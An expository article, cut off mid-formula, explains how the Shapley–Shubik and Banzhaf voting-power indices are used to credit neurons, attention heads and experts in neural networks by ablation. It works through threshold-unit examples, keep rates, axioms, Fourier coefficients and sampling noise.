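# Crediting neurons and attention heads with the Banzhaf and Shapley–Shubik voting-power indices

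## A neural network treated as a voting body

A voting-power index measures how often one member of a voting body can decide the outcome. The two best-known are the Shapley–Shubik index and the Banzhaf index. Political scientists use such indices to study parliaments, councils and shareholder meetings, where the number of votes a member holds can be a poor guide to that member's influence. Machine-learning researchers apply the same arithmetic to neural networks, treating the parts of a network as voters and scoring each part by how much its presence changes the result. They use these scores to decide which parts to study, repair or delete.

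### Components and ablation

A neural network computes its output with many small units. A neuron multiplies each input by a learned number called a weight, adds up the results, and passes the sum through a simple non-linear function. A convolutional filter, common in image networks, applies one small pattern of weights at every position of an image to map where the pattern occurs. In a transformer, the design behind current language models, an attention head carries information from some words of a text to the positions where later layers use it. Some transformers also contain experts, which are parallel sub-networks within a layer, and a router that picks a few of them for each word.

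Here, "component" means any part of a network that an experimenter can switch off and score. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) uses the word just as broadly, for anything from a single neuron to an entire transformer layer.

To switch a component off, or ablate it, the experimenter overwrites its output with a value that carries no information about the current input. In zero ablation that value is zero. In mean ablation it is the component's average output over a dataset, and in resample ablation it is the component's output on another, randomly drawn input. *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (2024) adds a fourth option, the neuron's most common activation value.

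Zero ablation is the simplest method to run. According to *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026), Michel and colleagues used it in 2019 to test the 144 attention heads of the language model BERT one at a time, and found that most contributed very little. Those who prefer mean ablation usually argue that the later layers may never receive a zero in normal operation, so part of the damage comes from the replacement itself. In *Neuron Shapley* (2020), Ghorbani and Zou fix each ablated filter's output at its mean over a set of validation images, which blocks the flow of information through the filter but preserves the average signal to the next layer. They do not retrain the network afterwards, because retraining for every combination of filters would take far too much computation. Their scores therefore describe the network as it stands, and the network could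 perhaps learn to do without a filter that scores highly.

### Coalitions, weights and quotas

Cooperative game theory studies what groups of players can achieve together. A game consists of a set of players N and a function v that assigns a number to every subset of N. *Dimensions of Power* (Naudot, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) calls each subset S a coalition and v(S) its value, and sets the value of the empty coalition to zero.

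In a neural network, the players are the components, and a coalition is the set of components left working when the experimenter ablates the rest. The experimenter chooses the value function. *Using Cooperative Game Theory to Prune Neural Networks* (Diaz-Ortiz, Kempinski and colleagues, 2023) uses the network's test accuracy when only the coalition's neurons are active. The value function could also be the score that a language model gives to the correct answer on a single prompt. *Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to neurons in small digit classifiers, filters in an image generator and the 256 experts of the language model Mixtral-8x7B.

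The marginal contribution of component i to a coalition S that lacks it is the change in value when i joins:

v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)

Single-component ablation, or leave-one-out, removes one component from an otherwise intact network and measures v(N) − v(N \ {i}). This is the component's marginal contribution to just one coalition, the one containing all the other components, out of the 2^255 (roughly 6 × 10^76) that a Mixtral expert could join.

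A voting body is a game in which every coalition has a value of 0 or 1. In *Voting Power*, Napel (2017) calls a coalition winning (value 1) if its members can pass a proposal together and losing (value 0) if they cannot, and requires that a winning coalition stay winning when more members join. In a weighted voting game, each member also has a non-negative weight, and a coalition wins when its total weight reaches a fixed quota. A member is critical to a coalition if the coalition reaches the quota with that member but not without it.

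A voter's weight can be a very poor guide to whether its vote is critical. In Napel's opening example, three council members hold 48, 37 and 15 per cent of the votes, and a simple majority decides. Any two can pass a proposal and none can alone, so all three have the same power. *Reconstructing weighted voting schemes from partial information about their power indices* (Bennett, De and colleagues, 2020) describes a starker case, the European Economic Community of 1957. Germany, France and Italy had four votes each, the Netherlands and Belgium two each, and Luxembourg one, with a quota of 12. Luxembourg's vote could matter only if the other five cast exactly 11 votes in favour, which was impossible because their weights were all even.

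Bennett and his co-authors also connect voting games to neural networks. A weighted voting game is what computer scientists call a linear threshold function, which multiplies each input by its weight, adds the results, and outputs "yes" if the sum clears a threshold. The earliest artificial neurons worked this way, so a single neuron of this type with non-negative weights is a weighted voting game.

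### Five equal inputs and the credit problem

A unit with five inputs of weight 1 and a quota of 3 fires when at least three inputs are on. Suppose all five are on, and we ablate them by setting them to zero.

| Inputs on | Does the unit fire? | Does it fire after one removal? | Change from that removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | yes | yes | 0 |
| 4 | yes | yes | 0 |
| 3 | yes | no | 1 |
| 2 | no | no | 0 |
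| 1 | no | no | 0 |

Leave-one-out uses only the top row, removing one input at a time from the full set. It gives each of the five inputs a score of zero, even though the unit would not fire without them. An input is critical when exactly two of the other four are on. There are six such pairs, and leave-one-out tests none of them.

If the quota rises to 5, removing any one input stops the unit from firing, so leave-one-out gives every input the full score of 1, and the scores add up to 5 for an output worth 1. Leave-one-out therefore gives too little credit under the low quota and too much under the high one. The power indices are meant to divide the credit for a joint result among the components that produced it. Both average each component's marginal contributions over many coalitions.

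Trained networks seem to contain both situations. Diaz-Ortiz and his co-authors start from the observation that a full network is so redundant that it usually still works after losing many random neurons, whereas in a minimal sub-network each neuron is critical on many inputs. The same neuron can therefore appear unimportant in the full network but essential in the minimal one.

Philosophers of causation call the low-quota case overdetermination. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, borrows the standard example, in which Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment. Either rock would have been enough to shatter it, so the shattering does not depend on either throw individually. In Mueller's neural version, two neurons feed a third. Either one alone drives the third close to its maximum, and adding the other increases its activation only a little, so ablating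 just one has little effect.

Mueller argues that this puzzle also applies to continuous activations, where partial causes might be expected to leave partial traces. A saturating response makes a redundant cause almost as hard to detect as a hard threshold does, and researchers usually turn graded effects back into a yes-or-no list by keeping only the components above some cut-off. But he concedes that when several components push a network towards the same result, their effects mostly add up, so each has a measurable contribution. He also concedes that in 2024 nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. The five-input unit is best taken as the extreme case. In a real network, single removals should cause small losses more often than no loss at all.

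Newer evidence also suggests that the effects of single removals do not add up, though it seems to fit the high-quota case. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) covers ablations in Geneformer, a model of gene activity in individual cells. Features ablated together did less damage than their separate effects would suggest, with a ratio of 0.74 for pairs and 0.59 for triples, against 1.0 for single features. A third feature from the same biological pathway added almost nothing. The paper interprets this as redundancy. In a voting game, however, redundant members do little damage when removed singly and much more when removed together, as with the three-of-five unit. A unanimity rule produces damage that falls short of the sum, because the first removal has already done most of the harm. Whichever interpretation is right for Geneformer,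 adding up the scores from single ablations would give a misleading total.

### Where the analogy is loose

A single threshold unit is a voting body. A whole network is one only approximately.

A bill either passes or fails, but a network's accuracy can fall gradually as components are removed. Naudot et al. therefore work mainly with real-valued games in their guide to explaining AI systems. In these games, components no longer divide sharply into critical and non-critical, but their marginal contributions can still be computed. The convention that the empty coalition is worth zero also needs care, because a classifier of the ten digits with every component ablated will still be right about one time in ten by chance.

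**Negative contributions.** Unlike another yes vote, which can never sink a bill, another working component can lower the value. When Dixit's team removed the lowest-scoring expert from Mixtral, accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems rose slightly above its original level of about 65 per cent. *Influence Score and Transformers interpretability* (2026) examines a classifier that labels its inputs INJECTION or BENIGN, in which some attention heads push towards one label and some towards the other. The sign of a head's contribution depends on which label the experimenter chose to score, so a negative number need not mean that the head is defective. *Solving Weighted Voting Game Design Problems Optimally* (2012) describes threshold functions as essentially weighted voting games that allow negative weights, so a threshold unit can represent this simple kind of opposition.

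Other interactions cannot be represented by any set of weights. Ghorbani and Zou imagine two neurons that improve performance when both are present or both are absent, and harm it when only one is present. If the good states have a value of 1 and the bad states 0, each neuron contributes +1 when its partner is present and −1 when it is absent. An even average of the two contributions is zero, although the neuron changes the result every time.

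Voters vote at the same time, but the layers of a network run in sequence. Ablating an early component changes the input to every later one, and later components sometimes compensate for the loss. Mueller illustrates a further complication with a hiker who sees a boulder rolling towards him, ducks and survives. His survival depends on ducking, and his ducking depends on the boulder, yet he would also have survived without the boulder. Similarly, the output may depend heavily on a later component, and that component on an early one, even though ablating the early one hardly affects the output.

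A neural network treated as a voting body may have no fixed quota. Napel points out that many real voting rules have no weights and quota, among them the US federal system with its two chambers and a president. One of his abstract examples has six members and amounts to the rule that a coalition wins if it contains both A and B, both C and D, or both E and F. Read as a network, it has three two-step paths, and the output survives as long as one path is intact. No weights and quota can reproduce this rule. AB and CD both win, so the weights of A, B, C and D would have to add up to at least twice the quota, but AC and BD both lose, so the same four weights would have to add up to less than that. Three short parallel paths like these are not unusual in a neural network. Even where a quota existed, it would change from one prompt to the next, because an answer has to beat its strongest rival,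 and the rival's score changes with the prompt and with the ablation.

An index can still be computed for a network, since it needs only a value for each coalition, but the score is harder to interpret. It gives an average change in some chosen measurement, whereas in a council it gives how often a member's vote decides the outcome.

### Origins of the indices and the questions they raise

In 1946, Lionel Penrose proposed measuring a voter's power by the chance of being decisive when everyone else votes at random. Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik derived a different index from game theory in *A Method for Evaluating the Distribution of Power in a Committee System* (1954). In 1965, the lawyer John Banzhaf reinvented much of Penrose's forgotten approach while criticising weighted voting in the United States. Felsenthal and Machover argue in *Voting Power Measurement* (2004) that the Penrose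 and Banzhaf approach measures influence over the outcome, whereas the Shapley–Shubik index measures an expected share of a fixed prize, and that treating them as the same led to decades of confusion.

The same difference applies to networks, where a researcher may want to know how much a component can change the output or what share of the output to credit to it. The difference matters most for diffuse computation, in which many weak components jointly produce an output and none is needed on its own. How does each index score a hundred interchangeable components, and how do those scores change when one strong component is added? Published methods often report that a few components dominate. Is this a property of the network, or can it result from the choice of coalitions, metric and replacement value? If the top-scored components are ablated together, or if all the others are ablated instead,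 does the network behave as expected from the scores?

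## The two indices and the coalitions they average over

The Shapley–Shubik and Banzhaf indices both average a component's marginal contributions to coalitions of the other components. They differ only in how much weight they give each coalition.

### Orderings and coalitions

Shapley and Shubik explained their index with a story, which Straffin (1988) quotes in *The Shapley–Shubik and Banzhaf power indices as probabilities*. Everyone in a group supports a bill, and they vote for it one after another. The bill passes as soon as the yes votes reach a majority, and the member who cast the deciding vote gets the credit. A member's index is the probability of getting the credit when the voting order is random. Shapley and Shubik suggested reading the order as a ranking by enthusiasm, with the keenest members first, because they did not expect real ballots to work this way.

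With n components there are n! orderings. Let P stand for the set of components ahead of component i in an ordering. The Shapley value of i is

φᵢ = (1/n!) × Σ [v(P ∪ {i}) − v(P)], summed over all orderings.

In a voting game, the bracket equals 1 when adding component i brings the coalition up to the quota and 0 otherwise, and the formula gives the Shapley–Shubik index. The same formula works for a graded value function such as accuracy.

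Many orderings put the same set S ahead of i. If S has s members, they can come in s! different orders, and the n − s − 1 components behind i can come in (n − s − 1)! orders. The sum over orderings therefore becomes a sum over coalitions:

φᵢ = Σ [s! (n − s − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)], summed over all coalitions S without i.

The Banzhaf index ignores order. Component i could join 2ⁿ⁻¹ coalitions, and its raw Banzhaf value is the plain average of its marginal contributions to them:

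βᵢ = (1/2ⁿ⁻¹) × Σ [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)], summed over the same coalitions.

The normalised Banzhaf index divides each βᵢ by the sum of all the β values.

For five voters, Napel calculates Shapley–Shubik weights of 1/5 for the empty coalition and for the coalition of all four other voters, but only 1/30 for each coalition of two. There are six coalitions of two, so together they also get 1/5. The Banzhaf weight is 1/16 for every coalition. In general, as *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable* (2025) explains, the Shapley value weights all coalition sizes equally, and the Banzhaf value weights all subsets equally. Most subsets are of middling size, which matters more as the number of components grows. For a component with 100 others, about 96 per cent of the Banzhaf weight falls on coalitions of 40 to 60 members, against 21 per cent of the Shapley weight.

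### Weights of 2, 1 and 1

A unit has three inputs and a quota of 3. Input A has weight 2, and B and C each have weight 1. The unit fires when A and at least one of B and C are on.

| Ordering | Running total | Reaches the quota |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 2, 3, 4 | B |
| A, C, B | 2, 3, 4 | C |
| B, A, C | 1, 3, 4 | A |
| B, C, A | 1, 2, 4 | A |
| C, A, B | 1, 3, 4 | A |
| C, B, A | 1, 2, 4 | A |

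A reaches the quota in four of the six orderings, so its Shapley–Shubik index is 2/3. B and C have 1/6 each.

A could join four coalitions: the empty one, {B}, {C} and {B, C}. It is critical to the last three, so its Banzhaf value is 3/4. B is critical only when A is on and C is off, so its value is 1/4, and by symmetry so is C's. These raw values add up to 5/4, so the normalised index is 3/5 for A and 1/5 each for B and C. *How Banzhaf Makes a Victor* (De Raaij, Duchin and colleagues, 2026) uses the same voting body as its running example, with the weights written as fractions of the total.

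Neither index matches the weights, which would give A half of the power. The mismatch can be much larger. Leech (2010), in *Power Indices in Large Voting Bodies*, considers three voters with 49, 49 and 2 votes and a quota of 51. As in the earlier council of three, any two can pass a proposal, so all three have equal power, with a Shapley–Shubik index of 1/3 and a raw Banzhaf value of 1/2 each. If the quota rises to 52, the third voter loses all influence, because 49 and 2 votes are no longer enough.

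### Keep rates

Each formula also describes a random experiment. For the Banzhaf index, each component other than i stays on with probability 1/2, independently of the others, so all 2ⁿ⁻¹ coalitions are equally likely. The raw Banzhaf value is the average effect of then switching i on. In a voting game, this average is the probability that i is critical.

In the Shapley experiment, the experimenter draws a keep rate t uniformly from 0 to 1, then keeps each component other than i with probability t. This is equivalent to putting all the components in random order and keeping those that come before i. If every component gets a uniformly random arrival time between 0 and 1, the arrival times put the components in random order. When i arrives at time t, each of the others has arrived before it with probability t, and t itself is uniform.

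A function that Owen (1972) introduced in *Multilinear Extensions of Games* describes both experiments. It gives the expected value of the game when each component i is on with probability xᵢ, independently of the rest. It is linear in each xᵢ and equals v when every probability is 0 or 1. Its slope in xᵢ is the expected marginal contribution of i. When all the probabilities equal t, this slope becomes a curve mᵢ(t), the average effect of component i when each of the others is on with probability t.

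Owen (1975) showed in *Multilinear extensions and the banzhaf value* that the raw Banzhaf value is the slope at the midpoint, mᵢ(½). The Shapley value is the area under the curve mᵢ from 0 to 1. Leave-one-out is mᵢ(1), where all the other components stay on.

In the three-input unit, A is critical when at least one of B and C is on, so its curve is 2t − t². B is critical when A is on and C is off, so its curve is t − t².

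| Keep rate of the others | A | B | C | Sum | A's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.19 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.37 | 51% |
| 0.5 (raw Banzhaf) | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.25 | 60% |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 1.17 | 85% |
| 1 (leave-one-out) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 100% |
| Drawn uniformly from 0 to 1 (Shapley) | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 1 | 67% |

Every row describes the same unit, but A's share ranges from about half to all. At a high keep rate, B and C are usually both on, so either can make up for the loss of the other and neither seems to matter.

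Napel recounts that Straffin named the two assumptions behind these experiments homogeneity and independence. Under homogeneity, all voters share one probability of voting yes, drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, which leads to the Shapley–Shubik index. Under independence, each voter's probability is drawn separately from the same range, which leads to the Banzhaf index. Any given voter says yes half the time in both cases, and under independence this chance stays the same whatever the other voters do. Under homogeneity, one voter's yes makes a high shared probability more likely, so the chance that the next voter also says yes rises from 1/2 to 2/3. The Shapley experiment therefore leaves nearly all components on, or nearly all off, far more often than the Banzhaf experiment does.

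### Biased Banzhaf values and semivalues

The coin need not be fair. For any fixed keep rate p, the biased Banzhaf value is

βᵢ(p) = Σ pˢ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ˢ⁻¹ × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

which is the height of the curve mᵢ at p. Machine-learning papers usually call it the weighted Banzhaf value.

De Raaij and colleagues turned to biased coins after working on a voting problem in Ontario County, New York. The county has a 21-member board with weighted votes, and it hired one of the researchers to choose weights that would make each member's Banzhaf power match the population that member represents. For decisions that need three-quarters of the vote, the best weights gave the town of Victor, with 14.1 per cent of the population, 26.5 per cent of the votes, enough to block any such proposal alone. The researchers attribute this to the index's assumption of a fair coin. If everyone votes yes half the time,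 the yes votes cluster around 50 per cent and rarely come near a quota of 75 per cent, so the index depends on unusual events.

Their remedy is to set the probability of a yes vote equal to the quota. They tested it on the 16 New York counties that use weighted voting, again with a quota of three-quarters. In seven counties, the weights chosen using ordinary Banzhaf power gave the largest town a veto that its population did not warrant. In all 16, those weights were further from the populations than the weights chosen using the remedy.

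This remedy can change an input's share even when the winning coalitions stay the same. In the three-input unit, quotas of 60 and 70 per cent of the total weight produce the same winning coalitions, but A's normalised share is 64 per cent with the first and 68 per cent with the second, because the quota also sets p, the probability that each input joins a coalition. De Raaij and colleagues consider this harmless in their setting, where the law fixes the quota and the range of quotas that produce the same winning coalitions narrows as voters are added. No law fixes a neural network's quota, so the method would need another way to choose p there.

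A semivalue can use any probability distribution of keep rates from 0 to 1, and each semivalue corresponds to one such distribution, as Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) set out in *Nonlinear Axiomatic Attribution for Cooperative Games*. The uniform distribution gives the Shapley value, and a single fixed rate gives a biased Banzhaf value. Between these are the scores that Kwon and Zou proposed in *Beta Shapley* (2021), which use beta distributions to give more weight to small or large coalitions. They designed them for scoring training data, where some marginal contributions are mostly noise. Weber (1988), in *Probabilistic values for games*, studied a wider class in which even two coalitions of the same size may have different weights.

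### What the axioms settle

Game theorists often defend an index by listing conditions that a fair score should meet and proving that only one formula meets them all. Both the Shapley value and the raw Banzhaf value satisfy three such conditions:

- Symmetry: two components that make the same marginal contribution to every coalition get the same score.
- Null player: a component that never changes the value gets zero.
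- Additivity: if the value function is the sum of two others, each component's score is the sum of its two scores. The scores for the total over two prompts, for example, are the sums of the scores for each prompt.

The Shapley value is the only semivalue that satisfies efficiency, which requires the scores to add up to v(N) − v(∅), the difference in value between the full network and the fully ablated one. It satisfies efficiency because it averages each component's marginal contribution over all the orders in which components can join, and in every order these contributions add up to v(N) − v(∅).

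Voting games use the transfer property in place of additivity, because adding two games with values of 0 and 1 can produce a 2. Given two voting rules, the property considers two new ones: a coalition wins under the first if it wins under both original rules, and under the second if it wins under at least one of them. A voter's power under the two new rules must add up to the same total as its power under the two original rules. Napel reports that Dubey derived the Shapley–Shubik index in 1975 from this property, symmetry, the null-player condition and the requirement that the voters' powers sum to one. Four years later, Dubey and Shapley obtained the Banzhaf index by changing only the required sum, to the total number of times any voter is critical, divided by 2ⁿ⁻¹. Napel admits that this scaling is artificial. In *Shapley–Shubik and Banzhaf indices revisited* (2001), Laruelle and Valenciano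 replaced most of the conditions with plainer ones, and the two lists again differ in a single axiom.

The Banzhaf value has a more natural property, called 2-efficiency. According to *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* (2025), no other probabilistic value satisfies it. If an experimenter ties two components together and always keeps or ablates them as one, the merged component's Banzhaf value is the sum of the two original values. For example, B and C each have a Banzhaf value of 1/4, and tying them together gives the pair a value of 1/2. The pair's Shapley value is also 1/2, but the separate Shapley values of B and C add up to only 1/3. This property matters in a network because the experimenter decides what counts as one component. However, it covers only the merged pair, and A's Banzhaf value falls from 3/4 to 1/2 when B and C merge.

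How much efficiency matters depends on the purpose. Kwon and Zou argue that machine learning doesn't need it, because multiplying every score by the same constant changes the total but not the ranking. They also prove that two semivalues with the same total in every game must be identical, so dropping the requirement of a fixed total also means losing a unique answer.

If only the ranking matters, the choice of index may make little difference. *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (2026) notes that raw Banzhaf values often rank a model's inputs in much the same order as Shapley values. In a weighted voting game, the two indices never rank two voters in opposite orders.

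Outside weighted games, the two indices can rank the same players differently, and Napel cites an example from Straffin. A bill must pass two chambers. The first has four members and needs two votes. The second has one member with two votes and three members with one vote each, and needs three votes. A member of the first chamber has a raw Banzhaf value of 0.188, against 0.172 for a one-vote member of the second. The Shapley–Shubik index reverses the order, giving them 0.093 and 0.105 respectively. A network whose layers run in sequence resembles these two chambers more than a single council, so it is worth checking whether the two indices rank its components the same way.

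### What normalising discards

Raw Banzhaf values have no fixed total, so many people divide them by their sum. Napel warns that the normalized index loses both its meaning as a probability and the transfer property.

In Leech's example with three voters, each voter has a raw Banzhaf value of 1/2 when the quota is 51. When the quota is 52, the two large voters still have 1/2 and the small one has zero. The normalised index of each large voter therefore rises from 1/3 to 1/2, even though that voter decides the outcome as often as before.

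Normalisation discards the total of the raw Banzhaf values, which contains useful information. In the earlier unit with five equal inputs, a quota of 3 gives each input a raw Banzhaf value of 3/8, for a total of 15/8. A quota of 5 gives each input 1/16, for a total of 5/16. The normalised Banzhaf value and the Shapley value are 1/5 for every input in both cases, so neither distinguishes a unit that any three inputs can fire from one that needs all five.

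Normalised scores are also hard to read when some components do harm. Raw values of 0.5 and −0.4 add up to 0.1, so dividing by the sum turns them into 5 and −4.

### Fourier coefficients and linear fits

Fourier analysis gives a precise account of what each index leaves out. It rewrites the value function as a sum of patterns, one for each set T of components. The pattern for T equals 1 when an even number of its members are on and −1 when an odd number are. The coefficient F(T) measures how closely the value follows that pattern:

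F(T) = (1/2ⁿ) × Σ (−1)^|S ∩ T| × v(S), summed over all coalitions S.

For a single component, F({i}) is half the average value with i off minus half the average value with i on. The raw Banzhaf value is therefore −2F({i}), as Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) record in *ProxySPEX*. It uses the first-order coefficient and ignores every other. Their formula for the Shapley value brings in larger sets:

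φᵢ = −2 × Σ F(T)/|T|, summed over all T that contain i and have an odd number of members.

Dividing by |T| splits each of these interactions equally among its members. In the unit with weights 2, 1 and 1, F({A}) is −3/8, F({B}) and F({C}) are −1/8, and F({A, B, C}) is 1/8. Multiplying the three-way term by −2 gives −1/4, or −1/12 for each component. This lowers A's score from 3/4 to 2/3 and the scores of B and C from 1/4 to 1/6, so the total falls from 5/4 to 1.

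Sets with an even number of members affect neither index. Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, show that the Shapley value depends only on the difference in value between each coalition and its complement, the coalition of all the components it leaves out. Ghorbani and Zou imagined a pair of neurons that help when both are present or both absent and do harm otherwise. Each coalition of these neurons has the same value as its complement, so both indices are zero.

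How much a first-order score misses in a real network has to be measured. Butler and colleagues zero-ablated random sets of attention heads separately in the early, middle and late layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a Meta language model, and measured its accuracy on multiple-choice history questions. Interactions between heads, especially heads in the same layer, accounted for a markedly larger part of the variation in accuracy in the deeper layers. Banzhaf values would therefore miss more of the variation in those layers.

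First-order coefficients also solve a fitting problem. Imagine running a network on all 2ⁿ coalitions and looking for the best additive formula, with one constant plus a fixed amount for each working component. If "best" means the smallest total squared error, those amounts are the raw Banzhaf values. Covert, Lundberg and Lee prove this in *Explaining by Removing* (2020) and credit Hammer and Holzman with the original result. For the three-input unit, the formula is

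−1/4 + 3/4 (if A is on) + 1/4 (if B is on) + 1/4 (if C is on).

It correctly predicts 1 when everything is on, but it predicts 1/2 when only A is on, although the unit does not fire then. Over the eight coalitions it explains 73 per cent of the variance.

Shapley values also come from an additive fit. The formula must match the values of the empty and full coalitions exactly, and the fit gives extra weight to very small and very large coalitions, as Fumagalli and colleagues explain. The fit for biased Banzhaf values weights each coalition by how often the biased coin would produce it, according to *Influence and interaction indexes for pseudo-Boolean functions* (2012).

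With independent coin flips, a single batch of random ablations can be used to estimate every component's credit, as Wang and Jia point out for the fair coin in *Data Banzhaf* (2022). The estimate for each component is the average value of the runs that kept it minus the average value of the runs that ablated it.

The same subtraction fails on runs from the Shapley experiment, because components there tend to be on or off together. When B is on, A probably is too, so some of A's effect is credited to B. In the three-input unit, B would score 1/2 instead of 1/6. Estimating Shapley values requires either random orderings or weights that correct for this correlation.

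### The dispute over which index to use

Political scientists have argued for decades about which index measures voting power. Felsenthal and Machover settled part of the argument by distinguishing influence over the outcome from a share of a prize. De Raaij and colleagues explain this distinction in terms of members' motives. Members who care about policy vote on the merits of each bill, and an observer who knows nothing about the bills has no reason to expect one split of the votes more than another, which favours the Banzhaf index. Members who want the spoils of office bargain for a place in the winning coalition, and the Shapley value addresses how to divide such a joint gain.

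Ignorance about which coalitions will form is a weak reason to prefer either index, because it can justify either one. Treating all subsets as equally likely gives Banzhaf, while treating all orderings as equally likely gives Shapley–Shubik. Supporters of both also invoke entropy, a measure of how little a probability distribution assumes. De Raaij and colleagues report that researchers prefer Banzhaf's fair coin partly because it maximises entropy. Faigle and Grabisch, in *Least Square Approximations and Linear Values of Cooperative Games* (2016), cite a result that the Shapley value is the probabilistic value with the largest entropy.

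Data from real votes have not settled which index is better either. De Raaij and colleagues describe a 2004 study in which Gelman, Katz and Bafumi examined state results in US presidential elections. Close results were more common than lopsided ones, which counts against Shapley–Shubik's equal weighting of coalition sizes. But the spread of the results did not depend on the number of voters, whereas it should shrink as the electorate grows if votes are independent coin flips, as Banzhaf assumes. An earlier study by Leech, of shareholder votes in British companies, favoured Banzhaf because its values were closer to observers' accounts of how much control large shareholders have in practice.

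Napel considers most debates about which index is better futile and, borrowing from the game theorist Robert Aumann, compares the indices to road maps and geological maps, which show different things about the same territory. In machine learning, *Shapley-based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization* (2025) makes the related point that any such score depends on a value function and a choice of weights.

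Part of this dispute disappears in a neural network. The fair coin is an assumption about how people vote, and election results can count against it. In the Llama experiment, Butler and colleagues set the rate at which attention heads switched on and off by drawing the sets of heads uniformly at random. Heads have no natural rate for the experimenter to guess, so no fact about Llama could show the chosen rate to be false, though it could be a poor choice for a particular question.

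The choice of index therefore determines how much of the network is removed when measuring a component's contribution. A biased Banzhaf value at a keep rate of 0.9 measures what a component adds when about a tenth of the others are missing, and the raw Banzhaf value measures the same thing with about half of them missing. If the network barely functions with that many missing, its raw Banzhaf values reveal little about normal operation. The Shapley value averages over all keep rates, including those that leave almost nothing of the network, but its scores add up to the total. Input B in the three-input unit has a leave-one-out score of 0 and a raw Banzhaf value of 1/4, and both are correct, so a published score should include its keep rate.

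## Many interchangeable weak components

The simplest form of diffuse computation is a unit with n inputs of weight 1 that fires when at least q of them are on. The inputs are interchangeable, and unless q equals n, the unit can still fire with any one of them off.

### Equal shares and the square-root law

Each input has a Shapley–Shubik index of 1/n at any quota, because the n indices are equal by symmetry and must add up to 1. Counting orderings gives the same answer, because an input brings the total to the quota only if it comes in position q, and it is equally likely to be in any of the n positions.

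The raw Banzhaf value does depend on the quota. An input is critical when exactly q − 1 of the other n − 1 are on. With a fair coin for each, the probability of this is

β = C(n − 1, q − 1) / 2ⁿ⁻¹,

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a.

Suppose n is odd, so that n = 2k + 1, and the unit follows simple majority rule, so that q = k + 1. An input is then critical when the other 2k split evenly:

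β = (2k)! / (k! × k! × 4ᵏ).

Stirling's approximation replaces k! with √(2πk) × (k/e)ᵏ. The numerator becomes √(4πk) × (2k/e)²ᵏ, and k! × k! becomes 2πk × (k/e)²ᵏ. Almost everything cancels, leaving

β ≈ √(4πk) / (2πk) = 1/√(πk) ≈ √(2/(πn)).

This is Penrose's square-root law, and *Square root voting system, optimal threshold and π* (2011) derives it in the same way. If a unit has four times as many inputs, each input has half the raw value. The raw values of all n inputs add up to about √(2n/π).

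### A unit with 101 inputs

The table gives one input's scores in a unit with 101 inputs, first under simple majority and then under a quota of about two-thirds.

| Score of each input | Quota 51 | Quota 67 |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley–Shubik index | 0.0099 | 0.0099 |
| Normalised Banzhaf index | 0.0099 | 0.0099 |
| Raw Banzhaf value (keep rate 0.5) | 0.080 | 0.0005 |
| Biased Banzhaf value, keep rate 0.66 | 0.0004 | 0.084 |
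| Biased Banzhaf value, keep rate 0.9 | 5 × 10⁻²⁴ | 6 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| Single-component ablation | 0 | 0 |

At quota 51, the raw Banzhaf values add up to about 8, although the output is worth only 1. The sum is the average number of inputs that could each change the output alone when a fair coin decides whether each input is on or ablated. In about 16 per cent of cases, exactly 50 or 51 inputs are on and 51 inputs could each change the output, while in the rest no single input could.

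At quota 67, the sum of the raw values is only 0.046. If a fair coin decides whether each of the other 100 inputs is on, about 50 will be on, with a standard deviation of 5. An input is now critical only when exactly 66 of the others are on, which is more than three standard deviations above the average. Each raw value is therefore about 174 times smaller than at quota 51, but dividing by the sum gives 0.0099 at both quotas, so the normalised scores don't distinguish the two units.

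The raw Banzhaf value falls much further in larger units. With 1,001 inputs, it is 0.025 under simple majority but about 5 × 10⁻²⁷ under a two-thirds quota.

The curve of average effect against keep rate explains the whole table. The area under the curve is the Shapley–Shubik index, which is 1/101 for every quota. With this many inputs, nearly all of that area lies in a narrow peak, which moves right as the quota rises, from a keep rate of 0.50 for quota 51 to 0.66 for quota 67. A score taken at one fixed keep rate is large if that rate falls on the peak and close to zero otherwise.

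Single-component ablation measures each input's effect at a keep rate of 1, well away from both peaks. Removing any one input leaves 100 on, so the unit still fires and every input scores zero. To stop the unit, an experimenter would have to remove 51 inputs together at quota 51, or 35 at quota 67, and single removals cannot reveal either number.

These extremes come from the threshold. If the output rose by 1/101 with each working input, every score in the table would be 0.0099. A real network probably lies between the two cases, and comparing its scores at several keep rates would give some idea of where.

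### Noise in half-ablated samples

At quota 67, the unit fires only about once in 1,500 runs when each input is ablated with probability one half. Suppose an experimenter runs 10,000 random coalitions and estimates each input's raw Banzhaf value by comparing the runs that kept it with the runs that ablated it. The unit will fire in about seven runs, and all the information about the inputs comes from those seven.

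An input that was on in all seven gets a score of about 0.0014, three times its true value. About six of the 101 inputs should get this score. About 17 should get a negative score because they were off in most of the seven, even though no input in this unit can have a negative effect. After normalisation, each of the six overestimated inputs is assigned nearly 3 per cent of the credit instead of 1 per cent. With only 1,000 runs, there is an even chance that the unit never fires, in which case every estimate is zero.

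At quota 51, the true value is 0.080, and the same 10,000 runs give an estimate with a standard error of about 0.01. The inputs are identical, so their ranking is still due to chance, but their scores look similar. Raising the keep rate to 0.66 gives an equally good estimate at quota 67. A ranking of weak components therefore needs error bars, and it also helps to know how often the sampled coalitions produced the output.

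### Unequal but small weights

Trained components rarely have identical effects. In 1952 Penrose extended his formula to unequal weights, as Lindner and Machover (2003), in *L S Penrose's limit theorem*, recount:

βᵢ ≈ wᵢ × √(2 / (π Σw²)),

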